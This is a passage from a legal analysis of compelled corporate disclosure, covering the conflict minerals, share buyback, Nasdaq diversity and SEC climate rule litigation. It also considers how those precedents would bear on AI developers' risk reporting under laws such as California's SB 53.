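Congress had held no hearings on the likely effects of section 1502 before passing it, and testimony at later hearings was mixed. Press reports and an open letter from researchers suggested that the law had put miners out of work and driven some into militias. Randolph held that the government had the burden of proof and had relied on speculation, though he did not claim to know that the law would fail. The same lack of evidence had not hurt the SEC in 2014, when the question was whether the agency had acted reasonably under administrative law.

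This reasoning is hard to reconcile with American Meat. Randolph acknowledged in a footnote that the full court had not required such proof under Zauderer, yet he demanded it while assuming that Zauderer applied.

The majority gave as a further reason that the statement was not "purely factual and uncontroversial". Amnesty had argued that those words merely described the disclosure in Zauderer and did not set a legal test. Randolph considered himself bound by American Meat to treat them as a requirement, and he inferred that "uncontroversial" must mean something different from "factual". He asked, without answering, whether a label saying that engines contribute to global warming would be fact or opinion, and whether judges should assess controversy when a law passes or years later, when opinion may have changed.

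He was more definite that the statutory definition could not turn the label into a fact. Otherwise, as NAM had argued, the government could define "fair trade" or "environmentally sustainable" itself and make companies say that their products were neither.

### Judge Srinivasan's dissent

Srinivasan began with NAM's concession that the government could make a company find out which of its products failed the statutory definition and list them in a public report. NAM would presumably also have accepted having to describe those products by quoting the definition in full. Srinivasan could not see why a shorthand for the definition should raise a constitutional problem if the full definition did not.

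Srinivasan argued that readers were unlikely to misunderstand the phrase, because it appeared in quotation marks, which marked it as a term of art, in a report about the company's efforts to trace its minerals. The company could also add anything it liked. The SEC had suggested that a company in the phone maker's position could write that it was unable to determine where its minerals came from, and that federal securities law therefore required it to describe its products this way. Srinivasan did not consider that a confession, though companies would rather not publish it, just as they would rather not publish high calorie counts.

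He took "uncontroversial" to mean that nobody could dispute the statement's accuracy. A contested subject did not make a disclosure controversial, because the full court had upheld the meat labels even though they had provoked a trade dispute with Canada and Mexico. He also accepted limits on the government's power to define words. It could not define "peace" as "war". Nor could it turn "environmentally unsustainable" into a fact by attaching an emissions threshold, because readers would still take the phrase as an opinion.

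Those limits answer much of the majority's concern about loaded definitions. They also make the outcome depend on how readers understand "conflict free", and neither opinion cited evidence about readers. The Supreme Court later moved away from Srinivasan's view of what "uncontroversial" means. In NIFLA, the 2018 case about notices in pregnancy clinics, the majority gave weight to whether a notice's topic was controversial as well as whether the notice was accurate.

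Srinivasan's objection to the advertising limit has held up better. Under the majority's rule, courts would review a duty to print the phrase on every phone box more leniently than a duty to post it once a year on a website, even though any company would prefer the website. Randolph blamed this anomaly on American Meat, which had extended Zauderer beyond deception. Srinivasan answered that the anomaly would remain even if the disclosure was meant to prevent deception. He added that no other court had confined Zauderer to advertisements and product labels.

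He would have upheld the rule even under Central Hudson. He defined its purpose more narrowly than the majority did, as reducing the money that armed groups earned from minerals. On that definition, the news that American companies were avoiding the region showed that the law was working. He also thought judges should ask whether Congress had acted reasonably on what it knew in 2010, especially in foreign affairs. Otherwise a law's constitutionality might change from year to year with the evidence about its effects. If the side effects were bad enough, Congress could repeal the law.

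The two sides disagreed about the evidence largely because they described the law's purpose differently. A legislature has much less to prove if its purpose is to inform buyers about a product than if its purpose is to end a war.

### How little the court struck down

The D.C. Circuit held that the statute and the rule violated the First Amendment only to the extent that they required companies to state, in their SEC reports and on their websites, that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The duties to investigate and to report the findings survived. The court did not decide whether the statute itself was partly invalid. Judge Srinivasan thought the SEC had chosen the phrase and Congress had not required it, and the majority said that if so, its ruling left the statute unaffected.

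No company ever had to use the label. The first reports were due nearly seven weeks after the April 2014 opinion, and before that deadline SEC staff announced that companies did not have to use any of the rule's descriptions for their products. Companies would need an independent audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

In November 2015 the full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. The trial court entered final judgment on April 3, 2017, setting aside the label requirement and sending the matter back to the SEC. Four days later, SEC staff went much further than the judges had. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), staff would not recommend enforcement against a company that filed only the results of its origin inquiry and left out its due diligence.

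| Duty | 2012 rule | After the 2014 ruling and staff guidance | After the 2017 staff statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire into origin and file Form SD | Required | Required | Required |
| Exercise due diligence and file a conflict minerals report | Required if the minerals may come from the region | Unchanged | Still in the rule, but staff would not recommend enforcement |
| Say that products were not found conflict free | Required after the transition period | Unconstitutional | Unconstitutional |
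| Obtain an independent audit | Generally required with the report | Only for a company that calls a product conflict free | Unchanged |

The 2017 statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce all of the rule except the label. The statement remained in effect for the reports due on June 1, 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Most companies have kept filing full conflict minerals reports anyway. *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, attributes this to unclear guidance and a reluctance to change a routine that worked.

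These reports now resemble the first of NAM's alternatives. Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* notes that their content and detail vary because the SEC sets general principles and does not supply a form. Apple's report for 2025, which 9to5Mac quoted, bases its conclusions on Apple's own due diligence and on information from outside audit programs.

### What companies have been able to find out

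In 2023, 1,017 companies filed conflict minerals disclosures, down from 1,321 in 2014. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 2023 filings and estimated that 97 percent of companies had inquired into the origin of their minerals. After that inquiry, 47 percent said the minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbors, 15 percent said they had not, and 33 percent could not tell.

Of the companies that went on to exercise due diligence, 62 percent still could not determine where their minerals came from. Only 15 percent could determine whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those reported that the minerals had not. In 2015, about 97 percent of companies that exercised due diligence could not determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, according to GAO (2016). Companies told GAO that some suppliers did not answer questionnaires, that others answered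 for every product they made, and that electronic parts moved repeatedly between factories.

If the label had taken full effect, most of these companies would probably have had to use it. That supports Srinivasan's argument that it was not an accusation, since readers would have seen it on products from companies that did not know. It also suggests that buyers would have learned very little from the label, because it did not distinguish a company with missing records from one that had paid a militia.

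### Violence in the eastern Congo

The law required GAO to assess whether the SEC's rule promoted peace, and the 2024 report was its last under that mandate. GAO compared the Congolese territories that the rule was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, using records of violent events from July 2004 to December 2022. It adjusted for mineral prices, rainfall, earlier violence and nearby violence. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced the occurrence or number of violent events in the eastern DRC. A separate analysis found that the rule had probably not changed the level of violence in neighboring countries.

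Violence also spread around small gold mines. In the average highly affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by 43 to 95 percent compared with the years before the law. Gold is easy to carry and hard to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the SEC's reach. Armed groups that earned less from tin, tantalum and tungsten therefore had a reason to fight over gold.

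Other researchers have found similar patterns. GAO cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, who estimated that the Dodd-Frank Act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. Bloem suggested that miners who lost their jobs had more reason to join armed groups. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results. After companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

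These findings do not isolate the effect of disclosure. GAO identified the most affected territories partly by a mining ban that the Congolese president imposed from September 2010 to March 2011, soon after Congress passed the law, and the ban may account for some of the change. The SEC disputed parts of GAO's method, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially alter the results. According to GAO's *Peace and Security Congo Has Not Improved Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rule*, experts told the agency that they would never have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, but they credited it with encouraging companies to buy more responsibly.

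The evidence supports the majority's doubts about whether the law would bring peace. It doesn't cover the label itself, which was never in force. The law may still have succeeded by Srinivasan's narrower measure, since armed groups do seem to have lost some of their income from tin, tantalum and tungsten. Defenders of other disclosure laws face the risk that judges will measure a report against the largest goal its sponsors announced.

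In Congress, opponents of the rule now cite GAO's findings. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), in January 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee reported it to the full House in March. In a June 2 letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026), Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, urged President Trump to end the disclosure duty, or at least revise or waive it. The president can order a revision or waiver of up to two years on national security grounds, but can end the duty only by certifying that armed groups no longer benefit from the minerals.

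### Labels written by conservative states

NAM's argument protects any company that objects to a government's description of its business, whatever the politics behind the description. Missouri discovered this after it adopted two rules for brokers and investment advisers in 2023 to discourage investing based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. The rules applied to advice that took account of "a social objective or other nonfinancial objective".

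Advisers had to tell customers about such an objective and get their signatures on a consent form, for which the state wrote the key language. According to SIFMA's *Court Enters Final Judgment in Case Striking Down Missouri Consent Rules* (2024), customers had to acknowledge that the advice was inconsistent with maximizing their financial return. Proceeding without the form was a dishonest or unethical practice under the rules, according to Proskauer's *Missouri Court Enjoins Missouri's Anti-ESG Rules for Financial Advisers*. Penalties included loss of registration, fines of up to $25,000 per violation and, for willful violations, criminal punishment.

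The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for banks, brokers and asset managers, sued the Missouri secretary of state, John Ashcroft, arguing that the mandatory scripts were compelled speech. On August 14, 2024, Judge Stephen Bough ruled for SIFMA and permanently blocked both rules throughout the state. He entered final judgment that October and awarded SIFMA its legal fees.

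The Missouri script had the same weakness as the conflict minerals label, because the state's definition could not make the required description neutral. SIFMA's *Court Strikes Down Missouri Rules That Violate Federal Law* (2024) explains that the state treated every aim other than maximizing financial return as "nonfinancial". Read literally, that definition would cover an adviser who recommended safe bonds to a retired customer, and the customer would have to sign a statement that made cautious advice sound like a sacrifice for a cause.

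SIFMA v. Ashcroft is a final judgment, which makes it firmer than many recent disclosure rulings, but the First Amendment problem with Missouri's script was only one of four independent grounds for the decision. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *District Court Holds Missouri's Anti-ESG Rules Are Preempted by Federal Law* (2024) lists the others as the vagueness of the rules and two federal statutes that overrode them.

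Texas tried a similar approach with proxy advisers, firms that advise investors on how to vote their shares. Its Senate Bill 2337, which was to take effect on September 1, 2025, covered recommendations about companies with certain ties to Texas. If an adviser considered ESG, diversity or other factors that the state classed as nonfinancial, it had to tell its clients conspicuously that its advice was not solely in shareholders' financial interest, and explain why. It also had to notify the company concerned and publish a statement on its website.

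The two largest proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, sued the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton. They argued that the law discriminated against their views and made them condemn their own work, since they believed that governance and environmental risks affect a company's financial value. The firms would have written the required explanation themselves, but Texas had dictated its conclusion. In late August 2025, Judge Alan Albright issued preliminary injunctions barring Paxton from enforcing the law against the two firms and scheduled a trial for February 2026. The injunctions did not protect other proxy advisers, and they do not bind judges in other cases because they are preliminary orders from a trial court.

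## Share buyback reasons and board diversity in the Fifth Circuit

Two years before the Texas law on proxy advisers, the SEC adopted a rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their shares but let them reach their own conclusions. The SEC lost the lawsuit over that rule, but the decision is one of the more helpful precedents for laws that require companies to give reasons.

### What the SEC wanted to know

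In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, usually on the open market over several months. Companies spent nearly $950 billion this way in 2021, according to the SEC's *Share Repurchase Disclosure Modernization* (2023). A company may buy back shares because its managers think they are cheap, or because it has cash it cannot invest profitably.

Managers may also buy back shares to raise their own pay. Suppose a company earns $100 million and has 50 million shares, or $2.00 a share. Its chief executive gets a bonus if earnings per share reach $2.05. If the company buys back two million shares, earnings per share rise to about $2.08, and the executive collects the bonus although profits have not grown. A 2020 SEC staff study found that about 18 percent of companies that bought back shares based some pay awards partly on earnings per share.

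Since 2003, companies had reported their buybacks as monthly totals. On May 3, 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that required them to file daily figures once a quarter. Companies also had to tick a box if certain officers or directors had traded the shares within four business days of a buyback announcement. The rule further required each company to disclose the "objectives or rationales" for each buyback program and how it had decided the amount. The SEC told companies to avoid boilerplate and suggested, but did not require, that they compare the buyback with other uses of the money or say whether they considered the shares undervalued.

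### A company's reasons as facts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit nine days later. They argued that it compelled opinion, because a company's view of the benefits of a buyback is subjective, not "purely factual", and that buybacks are among the most controversial decisions a company can make. According to CCH (2023), the SEC replied that the rule did not require opinions, although a factual disclosure could refer to one.

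Managers who say "we bought the shares because we thought they were cheap" are making a factual claim about their own beliefs, and that claim can be a lie, even though whether the shares were cheap is a matter of opinion. The Supreme Court had drawn a similar distinction in Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg (1991), when it held that directors who misstate their reasons for recommending a merger can be misstating a material fact.

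On October 31, 2023, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel held in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* that requiring companies to give reasons for share buybacks was constitutional. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion relied on *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), in which the same court had upheld a Texas law requiring large social media platforms to tell users why they had removed a post, classing the explanations as purely factual and uncontroversial. Smith reasoned that a company's reason for buying back its shares is likewise a fact. He added that few subjects are more controversial than content moderation, so buybacks could not be too controversial for lenient review under *Zauderer*. He read *NIFLA* as establishing only that abortion is too controversial for such review. On that reading, very few topics would disqualify a factual disclosure from it.

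The D.C. Circuit had held in the conflict minerals case that Zauderer is limited to advertising, but the Fifth Circuit applied the test to a corporate filing without discussing whether that limit exists. Smith noted that the parties did not dispute that the rule applied only to commercial speech. CCH's account of the briefs suggests more disagreement, since the Chamber had argued that Zauderer should not apply because nobody was proposing a transaction. The court never explained why an SEC filing is commercial speech, so its opinion offers little help to a government that has to prove that a filing is.

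The rule then passed Zauderer easily. The SEC had a legitimate interest in the flow of commercial information, and investors knew less than managers about why companies were buying back shares. The harm from that gap only had to be "potentially real". The burden was light because each company would write its own explanation, and only in its SEC filings. Smith contrasted this with the government-written notice in NIFLA.

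The precedent has weakened since then. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's NetChoice judgment because the lower court had not considered the full range of situations the Texas law covered. The buyback ruling now relies on a decision that no longer binds anyone, although the justices did not hold that a platform's reasons are opinions. Challengers can also argue that the First Amendment ruling was unnecessary because the SEC lost on other grounds. The best reply is that the panel gave the agency a chance to repair the rule, which would have made little sense if its central requirement were unconstitutional.

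### Why the rule still fell

The SEC lost under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. Under the APA, courts can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning.

The SEC had said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects and had asked the public for data. The Chamber proposed three methods. The SEC could use academic databases to see how many executives' pay plans depended on earnings per share, and whether those plans correlated with buybacks. It could repeat a British study that had estimated how often buybacks triggered bonuses. Or it could examine how investors in other countries responded to more frequent reports. The SEC admitted it had considered none of these, and its lawyers first discussed their substance at oral argument,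 which was too late. Smith agreed with the SEC that securities law does not generally require it to quantify a rule's effects. But the agency had claimed to do so "wherever possible", so it could not ignore suggestions for how to do it.

The court also held that the SEC had not shown that badly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. The agency had cited research finding that companies about to narrowly miss an earnings target were more likely to buy back shares. But it insisted that the rule did not depend on such buybacks being common, because the mere possibility left investors uncertain. Smith answered that sensible people worry about a possibility in proportion to its likelihood and seriousness. He also found that the SEC had contradicted itself by describing the new information as valuable enough to make share prices more accurate, but not valuable enough for companies to lose much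 by revealing it to competitors.

Smith acknowledged that a justification could satisfy Zauderer and still fail under the APA. The conflict minerals rule, by contrast, survived APA review but failed under the First Amendment. Congress had ordered that rule, whereas the SEC had chosen to write the buyback rule itself and so had to supply the justification.

Leaving the wording to companies also helped the rule on one question by keeping the burden on speech light, but hurt it on the other, where Smith called the requirements "clear as mud". The SEC had forbidden boilerplate and offered a list of suggestions, but it did not promise that a company following all of them would be safe.

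The panel first gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule's defects, although the original rulemaking had taken more than sixteen months. On November 22 the agency asked for an indefinite extension, which the court refused four days later. On December 1 the SEC conceded that it had not managed to correct the defects. The Chamber then asked the court to vacate the rule, and the SEC took no position, according to Cooley PubCo's *Fifth Circuit pulls the plug on SEC's final share repurchase rule* (2023). On December 19, in a second opinion in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), Smith granted the request because vacatur is the court's default remedy. Deloitte's *SEC Makes Announcement Regarding Share Disclosure Modernization Rule* (2024) notes that the earlier requirements continue to apply. Companies therefore report monthly totals and do not have to give reasons for their buybacks.

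### Nasdaq's board diversity rules

A year later, the Fifth Circuit considered another duty to explain, this one from the Nasdaq stock exchange. Exchanges are private companies that write rules for the companies they list, but the SEC must approve any change. In 2021 it approved rules requiring Nasdaq companies to publish figures on their directors' self-reported gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity. Most companies also had to have at least one female director and one from a racial minority or LGBTQ+ group, or explain why they did not. Nasdaq checked only that an explanation existed, so a company could comply by writing that it prioritized diversity of thought.

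The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment and the National Center for Public Policy Research challenged the SEC's approval. A three-judge panel upheld it in 2023, but the full court reheard the case and vacated the approval on December 11, 2024, by nine votes to eight. Judge Andrew Oldham's majority opinion in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024) rests on the Securities Exchange Act and does not decide the constitutional claims, so it is not a First Amendment precedent.

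The Exchange Act bars exchanges from regulating matters "not related to the purposes" of the Act. The SEC argued that disclosure was itself a core purpose and that important investors wanted this information. Oldham answered with a history of the statute. Congress passed it in 1934 mainly to curb fraud, manipulation and speculation, and amended it in 1975 to make securities trading more competitive. It required disclosure of basic corporate and financial information as a means to those ends. Oldham concluded that a disclosure rule must have some connection to one of the Act's purposes, and that investor demand is not enough. Otherwise, he wrote, an exchange could make companies reveal their directors' religion, presidential votes or recycling habits.

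The majority treated the duty to explain, which Oldham called a "public-shaming penalty", as a separate problem. The SEC itself had described the evidence that diverse boards govern companies better as mixed. Even if they did, the majority reasoned, that would justify only publishing the diversity figures. To justify requiring explanations, Nasdaq would have needed evidence that boards with a good reason for lacking diversity govern better than boards with no reason.

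Smith, who had upheld the duty to explain buybacks, joined the board diversity opinion. The two positions are compatible because Nasdaq set a target and demanded explanations only from companies that missed it, while the SEC had not told companies how many shares to buy back.

Oldham also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political significance. The companies listed on Nasdaq were worth more than $25 trillion, and he thought few subjects were more divisive than diversity.

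Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, pointed out that nobody had rebutted the evidence of investor demand, which came from small investors as well as firms like Goldman Sachs and Vanguard. Large investors could get the figures by asking companies directly, while small ones relied on patchy public information. He argued that the Act required the SEC to approve an exchange's rule if it was consistent with the statute, without judging whether investors should want the information. If Nasdaq had misjudged its market, companies could list elsewhere. Higginson also cited Supreme Court decisions describing full disclosure as the Act's fundamental purpose. Oldham read those decisions as treating disclosure as a way to achieve honest dealing.

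The dissent is more convincing about investors, because materiality depends on what investors consider important. But investor demand alone sets no obvious limit on what companies could be required to disclose, and even Nasdaq conceded that a disclosure rule also needs a demonstrated link to corporate governance or investor protection. The SEC's finding that the evidence was mixed made that link hard to prove.

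The ruling directly concerns exchanges, whose powers the 1975 amendments narrowed. The SEC writes its own disclosure rules under other provisions, and Higginson accused the majority of confusing the two kinds of authority. A challenger could still quote Oldham's description of a "limited power to compel disclosure" against a rule the SEC wrote itself. Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024) concluded that the court may be receptive to challenges to similar requirements. Nasdaq told its listed companies the day after the ruling that it would not seek further review, according to BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024).

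### Agency rules and statutes as targets

A federal agency that wanted AI developers to report on risk would have to meet both of these requirements as well as satisfy the First Amendment. If the SEC used its existing powers to make listed developers describe the dangers their models pose to the public, challengers would ask what that has to do with protecting investors, as they did about its climate rule. The agency would have a good answer for dangers that threaten a developer's value, but a much weaker one for harm that falls entirely on other people.

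The agency would also need to show its reasoning. The benefits of reporting on a catastrophe that has never happened are hard to measure, and the buyback ruling does not require the agency to quantify them. But if a trade group proposed a way to estimate them, the agency would have to use it or explain why it would not work.

Congress can largely remove the first hurdle by ordering an agency to act. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for training data. The commission would still have to defend the choices the bill left to it, but like the SEC in the conflict minerals case, it could reply that Congress had already decided disclosure was worthwhile.

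A state statute such as California's SB 53 does not need authorization from Congress and is not subject to the APA, so a court cannot strike it down because legislators ignored a comment letter or failed to estimate costs. The state does need evidence if a judge applies intermediate or strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. A loss on that ground is harder to repair because the state usually has to change what the law requires, while an agency that loses under the APA may be able to adopt the same rule again with better reasons.

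### Explaining a safety decision

SB 53 imposes a duty much like the one in the buyback rule. A large frontier developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish a justification for the change. If the developer dropped a test because its staff no longer found the results informative, it could say so in its own words. Under Smith's reasoning, that reason is a fact about the company's own decision, even if outsiders think the decision was reckless.

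The comparison fails when a law requires developers to say what a model might do. "We released the model because our reviewers judged the risk acceptable" reports a past decision. "The model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon" is a forecast, and the Fifth Circuit did not hold that forecasts are facts. This is a problem for legislators because the public learns very little from the first statement without something like the second. A law that requires more useful explanations therefore gets less protection from the buyback ruling.

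A buyback is also a transaction between a company and its investors, which is probably why the commercial speech question received so little attention. AI developers would contest whether their risk reports are commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit has already refused to treat reports as commercial speech when a state law made online services "opine on" risks to children. Mayer Brown argued in *SEC's buyback rule setback may foreshadow the fate of its climate rule* that buyback information may be factual and uncontroversial in ways that information about emissions and their risks is not. Developers could also make this argument about catastrophic risks from AI.

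A law that set a safety standard and made developers explain any departure from it would look more like Nasdaq's rules. Oldham's remark about public shaming has no constitutional force, but challengers would certainly quote it. Legislators could weaken the comparison by asking every developer for its reasons, including those that met the standard.

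## The SEC climate rule of 2024 and its unfinished litigation

On March 6, 2024, less than three months after the Fifth Circuit vacated the buyback rule, the SEC voted 3 to 2 to adopt a far larger disclosure rule requiring public companies to report on climate change in their registration statements and annual reports. Business groups and Republican-led states sued, and both sides filed full briefs on whether the rule compelled speech. No court has decided that question, because the SEC stopped defending the rule before oral argument.

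### What companies already had to report

Companies had some duty to discuss climate change long before 2024. In February 2010 the SEC published guidance on how its existing rules applied to the subject. It pointed companies to the sections of a filing on business, legal proceedings, risk factors, and management's discussion and analysis. The guidance covered new laws, international agreements, shifts in demand and the physical effects of a changing climate.

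The guidance created no new duty, so disclosure depended on whether the matter was material to the particular company. An insurer with many customers on the Florida coast might have to discuss hurricanes, and a coal producer might have to discuss a bill to limit power plant emissions, while a software company might have nothing to report. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said the agency was taking no position on whether the climate was changing or why.

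By 2024 the SEC had concluded that this approach produced poor information. In the release adopting the new rule, it cited a "need to improve the consistency, comparability, and reliability" of what companies told investors about climate. The challengers thought the existing rules were enough, and the SEC now agrees.

### What the 2024 rule added

The rule applied to risks that had materially affected a company's strategy, results or financial condition, or were reasonably likely to, according to the SEC's *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (2024). It then asked for much more detail than the 2010 guidance. The main items, as the SEC later listed them, were these:

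| Subject | What the company would disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Climate risks | The risks and their effects on the business | If the effects were material or reasonably likely to be |
| Board oversight | How directors oversee climate risks | Whenever they do so, even if no risk is material |
| Risk management | Management's role, and the process for finding and handling the risks | For material risks |
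| Targets | The goal, related spending and progress | If the target materially affects the business or is reasonably likely to |
| Internal carbon price | The price per ton that the company uses in its own planning | If its use is material |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Total volumes, methods and assumptions | Larger companies only, if material |
| Severe weather | Costs and losses, in a note to the financial statements | Above set thresholds |
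| Carbon offsets and renewable energy certificates | Costs and losses, in the same note | If they are a material part of the plan to reach a disclosed target |

Scope 1 emissions are the greenhouse gases from a company's own operations, and Scope 2 emissions come from producing the energy it buys. For a trucking company, Scope 1 covers exhaust from its trucks, and Scope 2 covers emissions from the power plants that supply its depots. These figures could have been material if investors needed them to estimate what the company would owe under a state's upcoming per-ton charge, or to check whether it was keeping a promise to cut emissions. A large total alone would not have made them material. An outside reviewer would eventually have had to attest to the figures.

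The weather requirement used fixed thresholds. A company would have had to report the costs of storms, floods, wildfires and similar events that it charged against income if they totaled at least one percent of its pretax income, or $500,000 for a company with $50 million in pretax income. Companies could have ignored any total below $100,000. They would not have had to decide whether climate change had caused the event.

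The SEC had proposed a broader rule on March 21, 2022. Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Moves to Formally Rescind Climate Reporting Rule* notes that the proposal also covered Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers, and that the SEC removed them from the final rule. The trucking company, for example, would have had to estimate the emissions from building its trucks, using data from manufacturers it did not control. Companies tracing conflict minerals had already struggled to get reliable answers from long supply chains. The 2022 proposal would also have required every public company to report its Scope 1 and 2 emissions, whether or not they were material.

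The SEC estimated that, even after these cuts, compliance would cost a company from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. The rule gave companies some protection from private lawsuits over their targets, transition plans, internal carbon prices and scenario analysis (testing a business against different possible futures). Nearly every public company would have had to start complying by its 2027 fiscal year.

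### The case that the rule compelled speech

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, stated the free speech objection most bluntly. Its *Petitioners Opening Brief* (2024) argued that the rule made companies "disclose controversial climate change views". The group reasoned that since companies already had to disclose whatever was material to their finances, the SEC's real purpose was to push an environmental agenda.

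The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petitioners' Joint Opening Brief* (2024) likewise accused the government of making climate policy "through the back door". It objected that the SEC had created a whole regulatory scheme for one topic and wanted forward-looking statements about it. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), the Chamber's partners in the brief were two Texas business groups and the National Center for Public Policy Research, one of the groups that challenged Nasdaq's diversity rules.

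In its First Amendment argument, the Chamber cited the conflict minerals decision and two other cases about unwelcome labels. In Gralike v. Cook (1999), the Eighth Circuit had struck down a Missouri measure that put a ballot notice beside the name of any candidate who did not support term limits. The Supreme Court later affirmed the result on other grounds. In Book People v. Wong (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered a Texas law that made companies selling books to public schools rate each one for sexual content. The court held that the ratings were not purely factual, because a seller had to weigh the context of each passage and community standards.

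Book People is the more useful precedent for the challengers because companies under the climate rule, like the Texas booksellers, had to exercise judgment on a subject the government had chosen for them. A company had to weigh uncertain evidence and decide whether climate change was likely to hurt it, although the rule did not prescribe a phrase like "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" or ask the company to grade itself.

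Another brief in the consolidated litigation, *Iowa v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, argued that *Zauderer* did not apply because the rule was not aimed at misleading commercial speech. The D.C. Circuit had rejected that narrow reading of *Zauderer* in its 2014 meat labeling decision, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question.

### The SEC's reply

The SEC (2024) argued in its August 5 brief that its disclosure rules generally get the lesser scrutiny that applies to commercial speech. It did not ask the court to exempt securities regulation from the First Amendment, but it cited the same fragments of case law that scholars use to support such an exemption, including Ohralik, Wall Street Publishing Institute and Full Value Advisors.

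The SEC then argued that Zauderer governed because the climate disclosures were purely factual and uncontroversial. It said they met the Zauderer test because they served a legitimate interest without imposing an undue burden, and that the rule would survive even if the court applied Central Hudson.

The SEC cited the Fifth Circuit's buyback ruling for both "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", though it had lost that case on other grounds nine months earlier. By the time the SEC cited the ruling, the Supreme Court had vacated the NetChoice judgment on which it relied. The SEC also cited a 2024 Fourth Circuit decision that upheld a Maryland county's requirement that gun shops hand out suicide prevention pamphlets. Because guns are a divisive topic, that decision supports the view that a disclosure can be uncontroversial even when its subject is controversial.

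In the adopting release, the SEC described itself as agnostic about whether or how companies manage climate risks, and the text of the rule is mostly consistent with that. A coal company that considered climate policy foolish could have complied by warning that the policy might reduce its sales, without endorsing the policy or accepting blame for global warming. Coal companies had been including such warnings in their risk factors for years.

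The materiality conditions helped the SEC in a similar way. A company that honestly concluded that climate change would not affect its finances could have left out most of the items. The challengers answered that a company would have to measure its emissions to know whether they were material. That is a serious complaint about cost, but a company that measures its emissions and decides not to publish the result has not been compelled to speak.

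The SEC's position was weaker on forecasts. The rule required companies to say whether new laws, changing tastes or rising seas were reasonably likely to harm them, and the buyback ruling does not treat predictions as facts. Item 303, which covers known trends and uncertainties, calls for similar predictions but lets management choose the subject. In the climate rule, the SEC chose the subject and prescribed a long list of details.

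A court could therefore have treated parts of the rule differently. Requirements to disclose tons of emissions and storm losses are close to the calorie-count requirements that courts have upheld, although emissions figures often depend on estimates. Forecasts are closer to opinion, so requirements to disclose them might have received intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit later drew a similar distinction between emissions reports and climate risk reports under California's laws.

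Under intermediate scrutiny, the result might have depended on how the judges described the rule's purpose, as it did in the conflict minerals case. Publishing the information would largely achieve the purpose of informing investors, but the SEC had not tried to show that the rule would reduce emissions, which the challengers suspected was its purpose. Having learned from its earlier defeat, the SEC claimed only that the climate rule would help investors.

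Some free speech advocates supported the SEC. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which often sues the government over restrictions on expression, filed a brief on the agency's side on behalf of 17 First Amendment scholars (Knight Institute, *Iowa v. Securities Exchange Commission*, 2024). The consumer group Public Citizen also filed a brief arguing that the disclosures satisfied the First Amendment standard for commercial speech.

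### Authority and major questions

Free speech was a secondary issue in the case. It takes up about seven of the 67 pages in the Chamber's opening brief, after the arguments that the SEC had reasoned badly and exceeded its authority. The Chamber argued that the securities laws let the agency require only material, financially related information. It also argued that the major questions doctrine required clear permission from Congress, which had considered but not passed climate disclosure bills.

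The SEC answered that the doctrine did not apply because the rule regulated the securities markets, not the environment. The Securities Act lets the agency require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors, and the SEC argued that this covered any information important to investors' decisions.

These arguments matter for the speech question because judges usually avoid constitutional rulings when they can decide a case on other grounds. Even if the litigation had continued, the Eighth Circuit might have struck down the rule without mentioning the First Amendment, as the Fifth Circuit did with Nasdaq's diversity rules in December 2024.

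### How the SEC abandoned its rule

Legal challenges began the day the SEC adopted the rule. On March 15, 2024, the Fifth Circuit paused the rule at the request of two oilfield companies, Liberty Energy and Nomad Proppant Services. This administrative stay gave the judges time to consider a request for a longer one and implied no view of the merits. The Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council also sued, because they thought the rule was too weak to protect investors.

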